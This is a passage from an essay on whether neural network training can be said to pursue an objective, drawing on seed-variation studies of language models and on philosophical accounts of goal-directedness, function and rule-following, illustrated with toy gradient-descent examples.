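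This rules out the fitted ridge penalties as a replacement for dropout in these networks, but a different regularizer might still work. Once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so there is very little to match. The fitted values of λ were around one billionth. If we applied the method to a finished run of the toy problem, it would give a penalty weight of zero, even though distance from the start determines which solution the run reaches. So matching gradients at the end of training can't detect a preference among solutions that all have zero loss.

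### Language models with different seeds

Researchers knew well before these experiments that models with similar scores can behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other settings. Much of the early work on seeds used BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a finding that the results of fine-tuning BERT (training it further on a narrower task) can vary substantially with the seed, and that the initial weights and the order of the data both contribute. Sellam and others later released the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT trained from scratch with different seeds.

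van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that predict the next word, the type behind most chatbots. They trained 45 new models and added five existing ones, which gave them ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed both the initial weights and the way the text was divided into batches. For a given size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for nearly all seeds.

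The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

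The final loss usually varies very little. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five models with 300 million parameters differed in initialization and data order, and their final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Changing only the initialization, or only the data order, produced almost as much variation as changing both. Averaging the predictions of several models improved the loss, and changing either one alone was enough to get most of this improvement. The models must have made different predictions despite their nearly equal losses, because averaging identical predictions would not have changed the loss.

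Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured these differences directly for five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every possible next word the same probability. Up to about step 256, the models became more alike as they all learned how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as each began to use context in its own way. After that, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. For rare words, models ended up farther apart than before training. Each model's loss kept falling during these changes.

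Two models' predictions can diverge while their losses fall because the loss depends only on the probability each model gives the correct next word. Suppose two models first give four possible words 25% each. Later both give the correct word 50%, but one gives 48% to one wrong word and the other gives 48% to a different wrong word. The loss on this word falls from 1.39 to 0.69 for both models, while the KL divergence between them rises from 0 to about 1.8.

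Other measures make the models look much more alike. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained three kinds of network with six seeds each. From step 80 on, the models' log-probabilities for the words in a test set had a correlation of at least 0.93, even between different kinds of network. But correlation can miss real differences. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two models that have learned only word frequencies would correlate almost perfectly even if one were much more confident than the other.

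Michaelov and colleagues also found a pattern that recurred across seeds, datasets and architectures. The models' predictions first came to resemble simple word frequencies, then the frequencies of word pairs, then those of longer sequences. As they moved on to longer sequences, they became less like the simple word frequencies. The difference between a model's predictions and simple word frequencies shrinks early in training and then grows, so it fails weak descent over the whole run. This shows that a pattern can appear in every run without being something that training minimizes.

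### Unfamiliar inputs

The contrast between loss and behavior can be larger on inputs unlike the training data. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) tracked accuracy on a small set of such inputs over 10,000 training steps. Accuracy swung between 40% and 78% with one seed and between 20% and 67% with another, while the loss on ordinary held-out text fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2. Two models with similar losses could therefore differ greatly in accuracy on these inputs just because training stopped at different points in the swings. With only two seeds, though, we can't tell how large the swings typically are.

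*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Across eight seeds, accuracy on several standard tests varied greatly, even when the data order was fixed and only the initial weights changed. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is the exponential of the loss, was relatively stable. The tests may resemble the training data, so the result shows only that test accuracy can vary more than loss.

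We should also be careful when comparing a change of 0.008 in loss with a change of one percentage point in accuracy, because they have no common unit. Accuracy on a short test can move by a point or two when a few borderline answers flip, and averaging over several tests hides some of this movement. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models with 3 billion parameters had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5.

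Sometimes the final loss depends on the seed. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of an ordinary recipe that differed only in initialization and data order. Five ended with perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The losses of those five were within 0.04 of one another, and the worst run's loss was about 0.7 higher. van der Wal and colleagues also found two outliers among their ten largest models, both of which had sudden spikes in loss during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these two models' predictions were unusually far from those of the other seeds.

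### How much a few seeds can show

Pretraining is expensive, so researchers rarely repeat it many times at large scale. The study that trained the three models with 3 billion parameters used only one run for every other setting. *ReScraper* (2026) compares several model sizes but measures seed variation only for the smallest, which has 400 million parameters, using five seeds per dataset.

With only a few runs, it is hard to estimate how reliably training lowers a candidate function. If three in eight runs went wrong, as in *Through the Looking Glass*, three runs in a row would still all go well 24% of the time. At 95% confidence, three good runs rule out only failure rates above about 63%, and ten rule out only rates above about 26%. On the view that a disposition has to hold in a suitable proportion of cases, a few runs give only a rough estimate of that proportion.

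Rejecting a candidate can take far fewer runs. In the example with three training examples, a second run with one changed answer was enough to refute the separate penalties. Another seed would not have refuted them, because the run started at zero and used the full gradient, so nothing in it was random. The seed does matter in language models, but, as we saw earlier, even a very large number of seeds can't replace a change in the scale of the initial weights. We think a few runs under conditions chosen to distinguish a proposed regularizer from the alternatives are usually a more useful test than many runs that differ only in their seeds.

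### A shared path through prediction space

The most varied set of runs comes from *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, in which Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. They varied the architecture, optimizer, step size, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and random seed, and recorded each network at about 70 points during training.

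Networks with different architectures have different parameters, so Mao and colleagues compared their predictions instead. Each network gives ten class probabilities for each of 50,000 training images. The probabilities for an image must add up to 1, so a network's predictions are a point in a 450,000-dimensional space. The networks stayed close to a small part of this space. A three-dimensional map captured 76% of the structure of the distances between them, and a 50-dimensional map captured 98%.

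Architecture made the most difference to a network's path, followed by the optimizer and batch size. Other settings mattered little. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones of a similar design, but faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path once they began training on correct labels.

Part of this agreement is unsurprising. Networks normally begin by giving every class about the same probability, and successful ones end by giving nearly all of it to the correct class. The comparison of whole paths included only networks that reached zero training error, so all the paths began and ended in similar places. But they could have differed in between. With two images, a network can reach the same average loss by giving the correct classes probabilities of 90% and 50%, or by giving both about 67%. Mao and colleagues found that the networks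 didn't take the direct route, on which all images improve at the same rate. They suggest that the networks learned the same easy images early and the same difficult ones late.

The parameters don't show the same agreement. Mao and colleagues compared runs of one configuration from different starting points and found no small set of directions in parameter space shared by the runs. In *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, Xu (2026) studied small transformers that learned modular arithmetic (arithmetic on remainders). Each run soon settled into a region of three or four dimensions, but its orientation varied between runs. So a candidate based on the directions in which one network's parameters moved would probably fail with another seed, while one based on predictions might pass.

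A follow-up paper, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025), found that linear models trace out similar paths, and used them to explain why. Gradient descent on a linear model with squared error reduces the error in each direction of the data at its own rate. If three directions have curvatures of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the step size is 0.5, then after ten steps about 0.1% of the error remains in the first direction, 60% in the second and 95% in the third. The data determine this order, so runs that start with similar predictions follow similar paths. Images, text and sound typically have a few directions with large curvature and many with very small curvature.

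The analysis also shows that the agreement should break down when the initial weights are large compared with the weights the model has to learn. The runs then start with different errors, and their paths spread over more dimensions. Mao and colleagues report that neural networks likewise stopped sharing a low-dimensional path when they started very far from the usual initializations.

In linear models, then, runs can follow the same path as their loss falls without having a second objective. Gradient descent on the stated loss is enough, provided that the data have this structure and the initial weights are small. The path still depends on the update rule. According to the 2023 paper, natural gradient descent would take the direct route, but the experiments used only stochastic gradient descent, with and without momentum, and Adam. If natural gradient descent were tested too, we would expect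 the loss to keep falling but the path to change.

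## Is descending the same function under many conditions enough for having a goal?

If experiments showed that training lowers the same function from every starting point, with every seed and on every dataset, we could predict that the next run would lower it too. But water also runs downhill wherever it starts, and we don't think it has the goal of losing height. From the 1940s on, philosophers and scientists tried to explain goals without appealing to minds, and several of their definitions closely resemble the counterfactual test.

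### Feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines purpose by what an object does, leaving aside its internal structure. It defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. By this definition, a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose. A clock has none, even though its designer had one, because its movement isn't directed toward any particular final condition.

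"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behavior controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining distance to the goal determines the correction. A snake's strike at a frog doesn't qualify, because it is too fast for the snake to adjust. Gradient descent fits this definition well, at least with squared error. In the toy problem, where the loss is ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1)², each step is the current error times −η(1, 2), so a larger error produces a larger correction.

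Their account also covers runs that diverge. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots, the light turns it back more strongly, and with repeated overshooting the swings can grow until the machine misses the light altogether. They compare this to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths. The error in the toy problem also swings more and more widely at a step size of 0.5. A patient who spills the water still has the goal of drinking it, and a diverging run can likewise fail to reach a goal without showing that there was no goal.

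However, negative feedback is very common. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* examines the Watt governor, a device that reduces the supply of steam when an engine speeds up, and finds that negative feedback doesn't distinguish the governor from simpler stabilizing processes, such as a marble in a bowl. The farther someone pushes the marble up the side, the harder gravity pulls it back.

Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the marble because they count behavior as purposeful only if it is active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it. The marble's energy comes from whoever pushed it up. A computer that trains a network has a power supply, so training is active. But if the same computer simulates a marble in a bowl, the simulation is active for the same reason. Whether a process meets the energy criterion therefore depends mostly on the machine running it and very little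 on the process itself.

### Plasticity and persistence

Other accounts start from the range of conditions under which a system reaches its goal. The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite called this range plasticity. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* dates the concept to 1947 and builds on it. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that, for Nagel, a system is plastic if it can reach the goal state by different paths or from different starting positions, and persistent if, within limits, it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. Nagel's example is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. When the level rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it drops, the muscles release more.

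Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) tries to define exactly what it means for a response to suit its circumstances. In what he called directive correlation, an earlier event affects both the circumstances and the response, and each response leads to the goal in the circumstances it occurs in but not in the others. For example, a target ship's turn changes both the ship's later position and the torpedo's course.

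In training, the dataset determines both what the network has to do and how its parameters move. Changing the toy problem's correct answer from 1 to 2 changes where gradient flow ends, and each endpoint has zero loss only on its own dataset. Training therefore shows directive correlation.

The conditions we vary in the counterfactual test correspond roughly to parts of these accounts.

| What we vary | Counterpart |
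|---|---|
| Starting point | Plasticity |
| Seed that picks the minibatches | Persistence, since each minibatch pushes the run off course |
| Data | A goal that moves, like a ship that changes course |
| Step size and other settings | A change to the system itself |

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, treat both properties as matters of degree. They measure plasticity by how much longer a path is than the straight path a perfectly goal-directed thing would take to the goal. By this measure, gradient flow in the toy problem is perfectly plastic, because it goes straight to its endpoint. It is less plastic on the loss ½(x² + 100y²). Starting from (1, 1), it moves quickly in y and then slowly in x, covering about 1.95 units to reach a minimum 1.41 units away.

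They define persistence as how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. When training is noisy, the result depends on how we apply this definition. In the earlier one-parameter model, the correct answers are 0 and 2, and the average loss is lowest at θ = 1. With a step size of 0.1 and one example per minibatch, every step from θ = 3 goes toward 1. From θ = 1.5, the next step leads to either 1.35 or 1.55 with equal probability, so there is no persistence if we count single steps. Yet θ still moves toward 1 on average, because the steps toward 1 are larger than the steps away from it.

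On Nagel's and Braithwaite's accounts, we look for a goal state, whereas in the counterfactual test we look for a function. Looking for a state leaves fewer rival candidates. In the quadratic example, the functions px² + qy² rank points differently but all have their minimum at (0, 0), so they give the same goal state. In the toy problem, most runs don't end at the lowest point of the bowl M, so the natural goal is the whole line of solutions.

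A goal state gives us less information than a function does. We can't use it to tell which of two unsuccessful runs did better, and sometimes it doesn't exist. Lee and McShea describe Israel Scheffler's objection that searches for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone were goal-directed, although objects that don't exist couldn't have provided any feedback. Training can also lack a goal state, since a loss like e^(−θ) has no minimum. The loss still falls throughout, so the counterfactual test handles missing goals better than the accounts it resembles.

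### Optimizing systems

Alex Flint's 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* applies a similar idea to computers, trees and construction crews. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when it is perturbed along the way. A crew building a house qualifies because if somebody removes a few walls overnight, the crew rebuilds them in the morning. Billiard balls in motion do not qualify, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

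One of Flint's main examples is a short program that uses gradient descent to find the square root of two. It starts from x = 1 and lowers (x² − 2)² with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, the program still reaches the square root. Flint takes the basin of attraction to be every number the computer can store.

The actual basin is smaller. The function is a double well, so a run from −1 ends at −√2. A run from 0 stops at once because the slope there is zero. From 20, the first step overshoots to about −11.8, and the run then settles at −√2. From 23, the run diverges. Flint's definition still applies if both roots count as targets and the basin runs from about −22.4 to 22.4, excluding 0 and the isolated numbers from which the steps lead exactly to 0.

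A reviewer of the essay pointed out that the clause about perturbations is redundant. A perturbation that leaves the system inside the basin just restarts it from another point there, and by definition the system reaches the target from every point in the basin. Lee and McShea similarly remark that persistence can be understood as the tendency to move toward the goal from any point.

For plain gradient descent with fixed settings, the reviewer's point means that changing the parameters halfway through a run tests nothing that a new starting point wouldn't. Adam is different in practice because it also stores running averages of past gradients, which start at zero in a new run. If we overwrite only the parameters mid-run, the old averages remain, creating a combination that no new run starts from. The clause is still redundant if the basin includes every combination of parameters and averages,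 but researchers who vary only the starting parameters would leave most of that basin untested.

Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a new target, a property he calls retargetability. A robot is retargetable because we can change a few numbers in its memory, whereas a ball in a valley generally isn't. Training is highly retargetable, since changing one label from 1 to 2 moves the toy problem's whole line of solutions. But a simulated ball is just as easy to retarget, by changing the number that sets the valley's position, so retargetability doesn't distinguish training from a simulated ball.

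### The marble in the bowl

Flint accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system, though only a weak one. Earlier philosophers saw such cases as the main objection to this kind of definition. Bedau calls this objection the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions and returns there after a push, so it is both plastic and persistent. So is a pendulum slowed by air resistance. Yet most people would say that neither has a goal. Nagel himself agreed that a definition that included such systems would cover nearly all processes and so be useless.

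This objection is especially serious for training because the same mathematics describes training and the marble. If the marble moves through thick honey, its speed is proportional to the force pulling it downhill, and its position follows the equation of gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where L is its potential energy. Adding momentum corresponds to putting the marble in a thinner liquid, where it keeps some of its speed. If plasticity and persistence don't give the marble a goal, they can't give gradient flow one either.

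Nagel replied that the variables controlling a goal-directed system must be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of another at the same moment. In a simple pendulum, the bob's position determines the force that pulls it back, so the two can't vary independently. Bedau tries several readings of this condition, along with a related proposal that the causes must not be too simple and direct. For each of the three conditions below, he describes a pendulum that meets it but has no goal, and we add a counterpart from training.

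| Condition | Pendulum that meets it | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | The bob hangs from a rubber band whose length varies with temperature | The step size follows a timetable |
| Two independent restoring forces | A magnet also pulls on a steel bob | Weight decay also pulls on the parameters |
| No simple, direct causal link | Traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber band | The gradient passes back through a hundred layers |

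Real training often meets all three conditions, but meeting them doesn't support the claim that it has a goal. It would be very odd if gradient descent had no goal until a programmer switched on weight decay.

Another reading requires the disturbances to be independent of the corrections. This rules out the pendulums, but it also rules out most systems that do have goals. In a healthy animal, for example, how much water the kidneys remove depends on how much the animal has drunk. Nagel revised the condition after Andrew Woodfield criticized his earlier position. In the revised version, the correction may depend on the disturbance, as long as the connection comes from the system's own structure and not from the laws of nature alone. If someone disconnects a Watt governor from its engine, for instance, its arms can be in any position at any engine speed.

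Gradient descent on a computer meets the revised condition. The training code connects the gradient to the update, and a programmer could remove that connection by deleting a line, or reverse it by changing a minus sign to a plus. It is less clear whether gradient flow meets the condition, because its equation sets the velocity equal to the negative gradient, and there is no separate part to disconnect. Bedau shows that the marble also meets the condition. If we slice off the sides of the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so the bowl's structure was responsible for the correction. The revised condition therefore does not distinguish training from the marble.

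According to Lee and McShea, the biologist Ernst Mayr instead called a process goal-directed if an internal program guides it, and "teleomatic" if only natural laws do. A program does control training. But Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports Nagel's objection that a program isn't enough to make a process goal-directed. The knee-jerk reflex is programmed, but it doesn't persist toward anything. The simulated marble is another counterexample, since a program controls its every movement.

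Suppes also quotes a passage in which Nagel doubted that the distinction has an objective basis in every case. Before Newton, people regarded falling stones and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was moving to its natural place. They stopped when physics improved, although the motion itself hadn't changed. Nagel also noted that classical mechanics can be stated in terms of extremal principles, on which a system follows a path that minimizes some quantity, or at least one where small changes to the path don't change the quantity to first order. So a physicist can correctly describe a planet as following such a principle without thinking that it has a goal. Similarly, saying that training minimizes its loss doesn't imply that training has a goal.

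### Value, fields and repertoires

Bedau himself thinks the marble lacks a goal because its movement has no value to anyone. He imagines an animal with an organ of balance built like a marble in a bowl, and a person who uses a marble in a bowl to check whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble moves as before, but its movement now benefits someone, and it has become part of a goal-directed system. He proposes that such a benefit is necessary for goal-directedness, but allows that it may be only intended.

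Training usually meets this condition, since people train networks to use them. But they typically value good performance on new inputs, while the stated loss measures errors on the training data. So a value-based account could give training a goal different from the function it descends. Varying the conditions could not reveal this goal, because two engineers could run identical code for different purposes, one to build a spam filter and the other to warm up a new computer. The two processes would respond the same way to every change of starting point, seed, data and settings.

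McShea defends a view closer to Nagel's. According to Lee and McShea, he observed that goal-directed things generally move within a larger field that directs them from wherever they are. A bacterium moves within a chemical gradient around its food, and a torpedo moves within the sound from a ship. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle directed by polarized light, and stresses that goal-directedness in this sense requires no intentions.

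The loss surface plays a similar part in training, because it gives a direction at every parameter setting. But gravity and a bowl also give a marble a direction at every position. McShea's account allows this because McShea wanted to describe how goal-directed systems are organized, not to find necessary and sufficient conditions for being goal-directed. Lee and McShea also say that their measures can't decide whether a system is goal-directed. They applied the measures to bacteria following a chemical gradient and a person following a heat gradient, which people generally agree are goal-directed. So a high score for training would show that it pursues its goal well, if it has one.

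Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, also defends goal-directedness as an observable property of whole systems, but he emphasizes that an organism has many possible responses and tends to produce the one its goal requires in the circumstances. In a related example, Flint compares a ball in a valley with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier stops the first ball, but the robot can lift the second over it.

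By this standard gradient descent does poorly. Its only response is to step down the local slope, so it has no other way to reach a lower loss on the far side of a ridge. Momentum can carry a run over a low ridge, but the run would move the same way if the ground beyond were higher. The engineers who supervise training have many more responses, such as cutting the step size, restarting from another seed or changing the network, and they choose among them by looking at the loss. We therefore think gradient descent by itself has a goal only in the weak sense that the marble does, and that the engineers and the code together have one in a stronger sense.

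### Mistakes and limits

Something that has a goal can normally fail at it. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) explains why this is a problem for accounts based on dispositions. Kripke considers someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. All their answers so far fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition", which gives the usual sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He asks what makes it true that they have been adding.

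A natural answer is that this person would say 125 if we asked them for 68 + 57. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. If the rule were whatever they are disposed to answer, their mistaken answers would be correct by definition. We could set the mistakes aside, but we would first need to know which rule the person was following.

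Training has real counterparts to quaddition. Programmers often clip gradients, limiting their size to prevent very large steps. The loss ½θ² has slope θ. If the code clips slopes at 57, it performs gradient descent on a different loss, which equals ½θ² up to θ = 57 and continues as a straight line beyond that. A run that starts at 50 is the same with or without clipping. With a step size of 0.1, the first step from 100 goes to 90 without clipping and to 94.3 with it.

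So the counterfactual test can distinguish these two losses, which a single run starting from 50 can't do. But the standard 64-bit format can't represent numbers above about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. If the clipping threshold were higher than that, no run using this format could reveal the difference. Rounding causes a similar problem with very small updates. If θ is 1 and the update is 10⁻¹⁷, the computer returns exactly 1, and training stops although the slope isn't zero.

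Dispositionalists have good replies to the objection that dispositions are finite. *The Individual Strikes Back* (Blackburn 1984) points out that a glass is disposed to break at infinitely many places and times, even though nobody will strike it at most of them. *Rules and Powers* (Martin and Heil 1998) argues that something can be disposed to respond to endlessly many conditions that never arise. Jerry Fodor compared idealizing away finite limits to using the gas laws, which we can do without knowing everything that would happen if a gas were truly ideal. These replies suit training especially well, because the code applies the same instruction, "subtract η times the gradient", to any parameters it gets, instead of listing its responses case by case. We can therefore say what it would do with more memory.

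Kripke argued that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on the program its designer meant it to run, and can't be determined from the physical machine alone. Similarly, we can call rounding in training an imperfection because we know which update the programmer intended. Fodor's comparison doesn't help here, because we could idealize away the rounding, the finite step size or the local minima, and each choice would give a different account of what training is meant to do.

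Local minima are the most important case in practice. In the lopsided double well from earlier, the loss is zero at θ = 1 and ⅛ at θ = −1, and a run from −0.5 settles at −1. We could say that the run failed to minimize the loss, that it succeeded in lowering the loss from where it began, or that it succeeded in reaching a point with zero slope (Harris's candidate G). With small steps, every run that starts left of the hilltop ends at −1, so we can't dismiss these runs as rare exceptions to a disposition that only has to hold in most cases. Bedau raises the same difficulty for Nagel's account, under which a faulty system would count as directed toward the wrong state because it is plastic and persistent with respect to that state.

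The counterfactual test checks only whether the loss falls, so the run that started from −0.5 and got stuck passes. The test supports the claim that training descends the loss, which is weaker than the claim that training aims for the lowest possible loss. Under the weaker claim, getting stuck was not a mistake. We think the run failed only by the standard of the programmer, who wanted a loss of zero.

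We could instead identify the goal by what counts as success for the process. Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* requires that genuinely teleological behavior end in a meaningful way, for example by registering success and moving on, or by abandoning the goal coherently. Before it stops, Flint's program checks that the slope is smaller than 10⁻⁸. By this standard its goal is a zero slope, which is again Harris's candidate. The program would stop at x = 0, where the function is 4, just as it stops at √2, where the function is zero.

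Blackburn's reply to the problem of error is more helpful. He suggests also counting a person's dispositions to check and correct their answers. Someone who forgets to carry will usually withdraw the answer after rechecking the sum, which is a reason to call it a mistake. Plain gradient descent never leaves −1, so it has no such disposition. But suppose a program trains ten times from random starts and keeps the run with the lowest loss. If each run is equally likely to end in either well, the chance that all ten end at −1 is 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the program keeps a run that ended at 1 and discards every run that ended at −1. It couldn't have made this choice using G, which is zero at both points. The program's self-correction is therefore evidence that it is minimizing the loss rather than G, which the individual runs don't provide.

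Kripke anticipated this reply and objected that people can also be disposed to "correct" themselves by replacing right answers with wrong ones. In training, the correction may favor a function other than the training loss. Engineers often keep the run with the lowest error on held-out data, which may not be the run with the lowest training loss. If corrections show what a process is aiming at, the whole procedure aims at low held-out error, even though every run descends the training loss.

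## Are there better grounds than robustness for naming the objective?

We could identify a training procedure's objective by which runs engineers keep instead of by how runs respond to new conditions. We could also edit the loss and see whether training changes to match, or ask which goal best predicts what training does. A fourth option is to stop looking for an objective.

We can compare these approaches with the counterfactual test by running two optimizers on the loss ½(θ₁ + 2θ₂ − 1)². Both start at (0, 0) and take very small steps. Gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2), and sign descent moves in the direction (1, 1).

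| Optimizer | Endpoint | Final loss | Distance from start | Largest change to a parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.2, 0.4) | 0 | 0.447 | 0.4 |
| Sign descent | (⅓, ⅓) | 0 | 0.471 | 0.333 |

The stated loss falls throughout both runs and would fall from any other start, so it passes weak descent with either optimizer. Under endpoint selection, a different function passes for each optimizer. Gradient descent always reaches the solution nearest to its start, while sign descent always reaches the one whose largest change in any single parameter is smallest. Neither function passes if we also vary the optimizer.

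### What the process is for

On an origin-based account, the objective of a process is whatever people designed or selected it to do. In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credits a 1973 article by Larry Wright with setting the direction of the modern debate about functions. Wright argued, roughly, that pumping blood is the heart's function because it is the reason hearts are there.

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (*In Defense of Proper Functions*, 1989) objects that Wright's "because" doesn't refer to the past, and she denies that her account overlaps with his. Under her 1984 definition, a thing can get a function in two ways. It can be a copy of earlier things and exist because of something they did, or it can be produced by something else whose function is to get a job done by making such things.

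Selection history and the designer's purpose both point to the stated loss as the objective. Programmers keep copying the instruction "subtract η times the gradient" because earlier copies lowered losses. A brand-new optimizer has no earlier copies, but it gets its function from the purpose of the person who wrote it. Including the designer's purpose also answers an objection in The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions*, that a newly invented gadget can have a function without any history of selection.

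Millikan's main argument for looking at history is that a thing can fail to do what it is for. A can opener that doesn't open cans is still for opening cans, and a diseased heart is still for pumping. Suppose a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus sign in the update rule, so that every run increases the stated loss, L. By the counterfactual test, training is now minimizing −L. On Millikan's account, the program is still for lowering L and has a bug.

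She also argues that we can't identify the normal conditions for a thing without looking at its past. A mouse is disposed to flee from cats, but not if it is underwater. She concludes that the normal conditions for a mouse are something like those in which the dispositions of past mice helped them survive. They can't be the ideal conditions, since an ideal world for mice has no cats. They can't be the average conditions either, because if somebody threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions would be those of outer space.

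For training, the corresponding conditions are the settings with which earlier runs succeeded. As we found above, this range of settings isn't neutral, because people choose them by looking at the loss. That isn't a problem for an origin theorist, who has already settled what training is for and needs the range only to say when training should work.

Origin does not always favor the stated loss, though. Suppose an engineer checks both optimizers on a held-out example with input (1, 0) and correct answer 0.3. Gradient descent's solution gives 0.2 and sign descent's gives 0.333, so the engineer keeps sign descent for its lower held-out error. But if sign descent starts at (0.3, 0), where the held-out error is zero, it ends at about (0.53, 0.23), where the error is 0.23. Held-out error therefore fails weak descent, even though the engineer selected for it.

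An origin theorist doesn't have to choose between the two. Millikan, in *Biofunctions*, points out that most biological traits have a series of functions, each of which helps bring about the next. Similarly, an update rule can be for lowering the training loss, thereby lowering held-out error, and thereby making a product that sells. This seems right to us as a description of what training is for, but it gives us several objectives when we asked for one.

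A function is not necessarily a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that an image classifier has the function of labeling images but isn't an agent, because its outputs don't affect its later inputs. A system trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, can learn to do something now because it leads to a reward later. Butlin is writing about trained systems, but we can apply the distinction to training itself. Each gradient step affects the next one, but plain gradient descent never raises the loss now in order to lower it further later. By this standard, it would have a function but not a goal.

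The biggest disagreement with the counterfactual test is about duplicates. Millikan imagines a cosmic accident that assembles an exact physical copy of a person. She holds that the copy's heart has no function, because it has the wrong history, and compares it to fool's gold. By the same reasoning, if a random text generator happened to produce a copy of a working training program, the copy would have no function either. But it would behave exactly like the original under every condition, so someone who wants to predict where training will end up can ignore the difference in history.

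### Changing the loss

We can also find out what the loss does by editing it. Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) argues that we explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed if its causes had been different. The relevant changes are interventions, which alter one thing and affect the outcome only through that thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes how theories of this kind came to use interventions in place of the older notion of free human action. Training is unusually easy to intervene on, because a programmer can change the loss and keep the starting point, seed and settings the same.

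If we replace the 1 in the toy loss with a 2, gradient descent ends at (0.4, 0.8) and sign descent at (⅔, ⅔). Both points are on the new line of solutions. If we keep the loss and switch optimizers, the endpoint moves along the same line. So the loss determines which line training reaches, and the optimizer helps determine where on the line it stops.

A single intervention can mislead us. If we change the loss to ½(2θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)², gradient descent ends at (0.4, 0.2) instead of (0.2, 0.4). But sign descent follows the same path, because neither slope changes sign and (⅓, ⅓) solves both problems. Someone who tried only this change might conclude that sign descent ignores the loss.

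To test whether the loss is the objective, we need to check whether training lowers whatever loss we put in the code. A change in the outcome is not enough, because moving the starting point also changes where training ends, and the starting point is not an objective.

In the counterfactual test, we keep the stated loss and vary the other conditions to see which functions still decrease. In the intervention test, we change only the loss and see whether training lowers the new one. Changing the labels belongs to both tests, since it gives the program a different loss to lower. Each test can rule out candidate objectives that the other can't.

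In the two-weight network with the loss ½(ab − 1)², the size of the difference a² − b² passes weak descent over a wide range of starting points. From a = 2 and b = 0, one step of size 0.1 reduces the difference from 4 to 3.96 and the loss from 0.5 to 0.18. If we reverse the sign of the loss in the code, the difference still falls from 4 to 3.96, but ½(ab − 1)² rises from 0.5 to 0.98. This intervention shows that the shrinkage, which is a side effect of taking finite steps, occurs whether training is fitting the data or doing the opposite.

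Harris's function G, the sum of the absolute slopes, has the opposite problem. We compute G from the loss, so G changes whenever we edit the loss, and each successful run ends with the new G at zero. Editing the loss therefore gives us no reason to prefer L to G, unlike moving the starting point in the double well.

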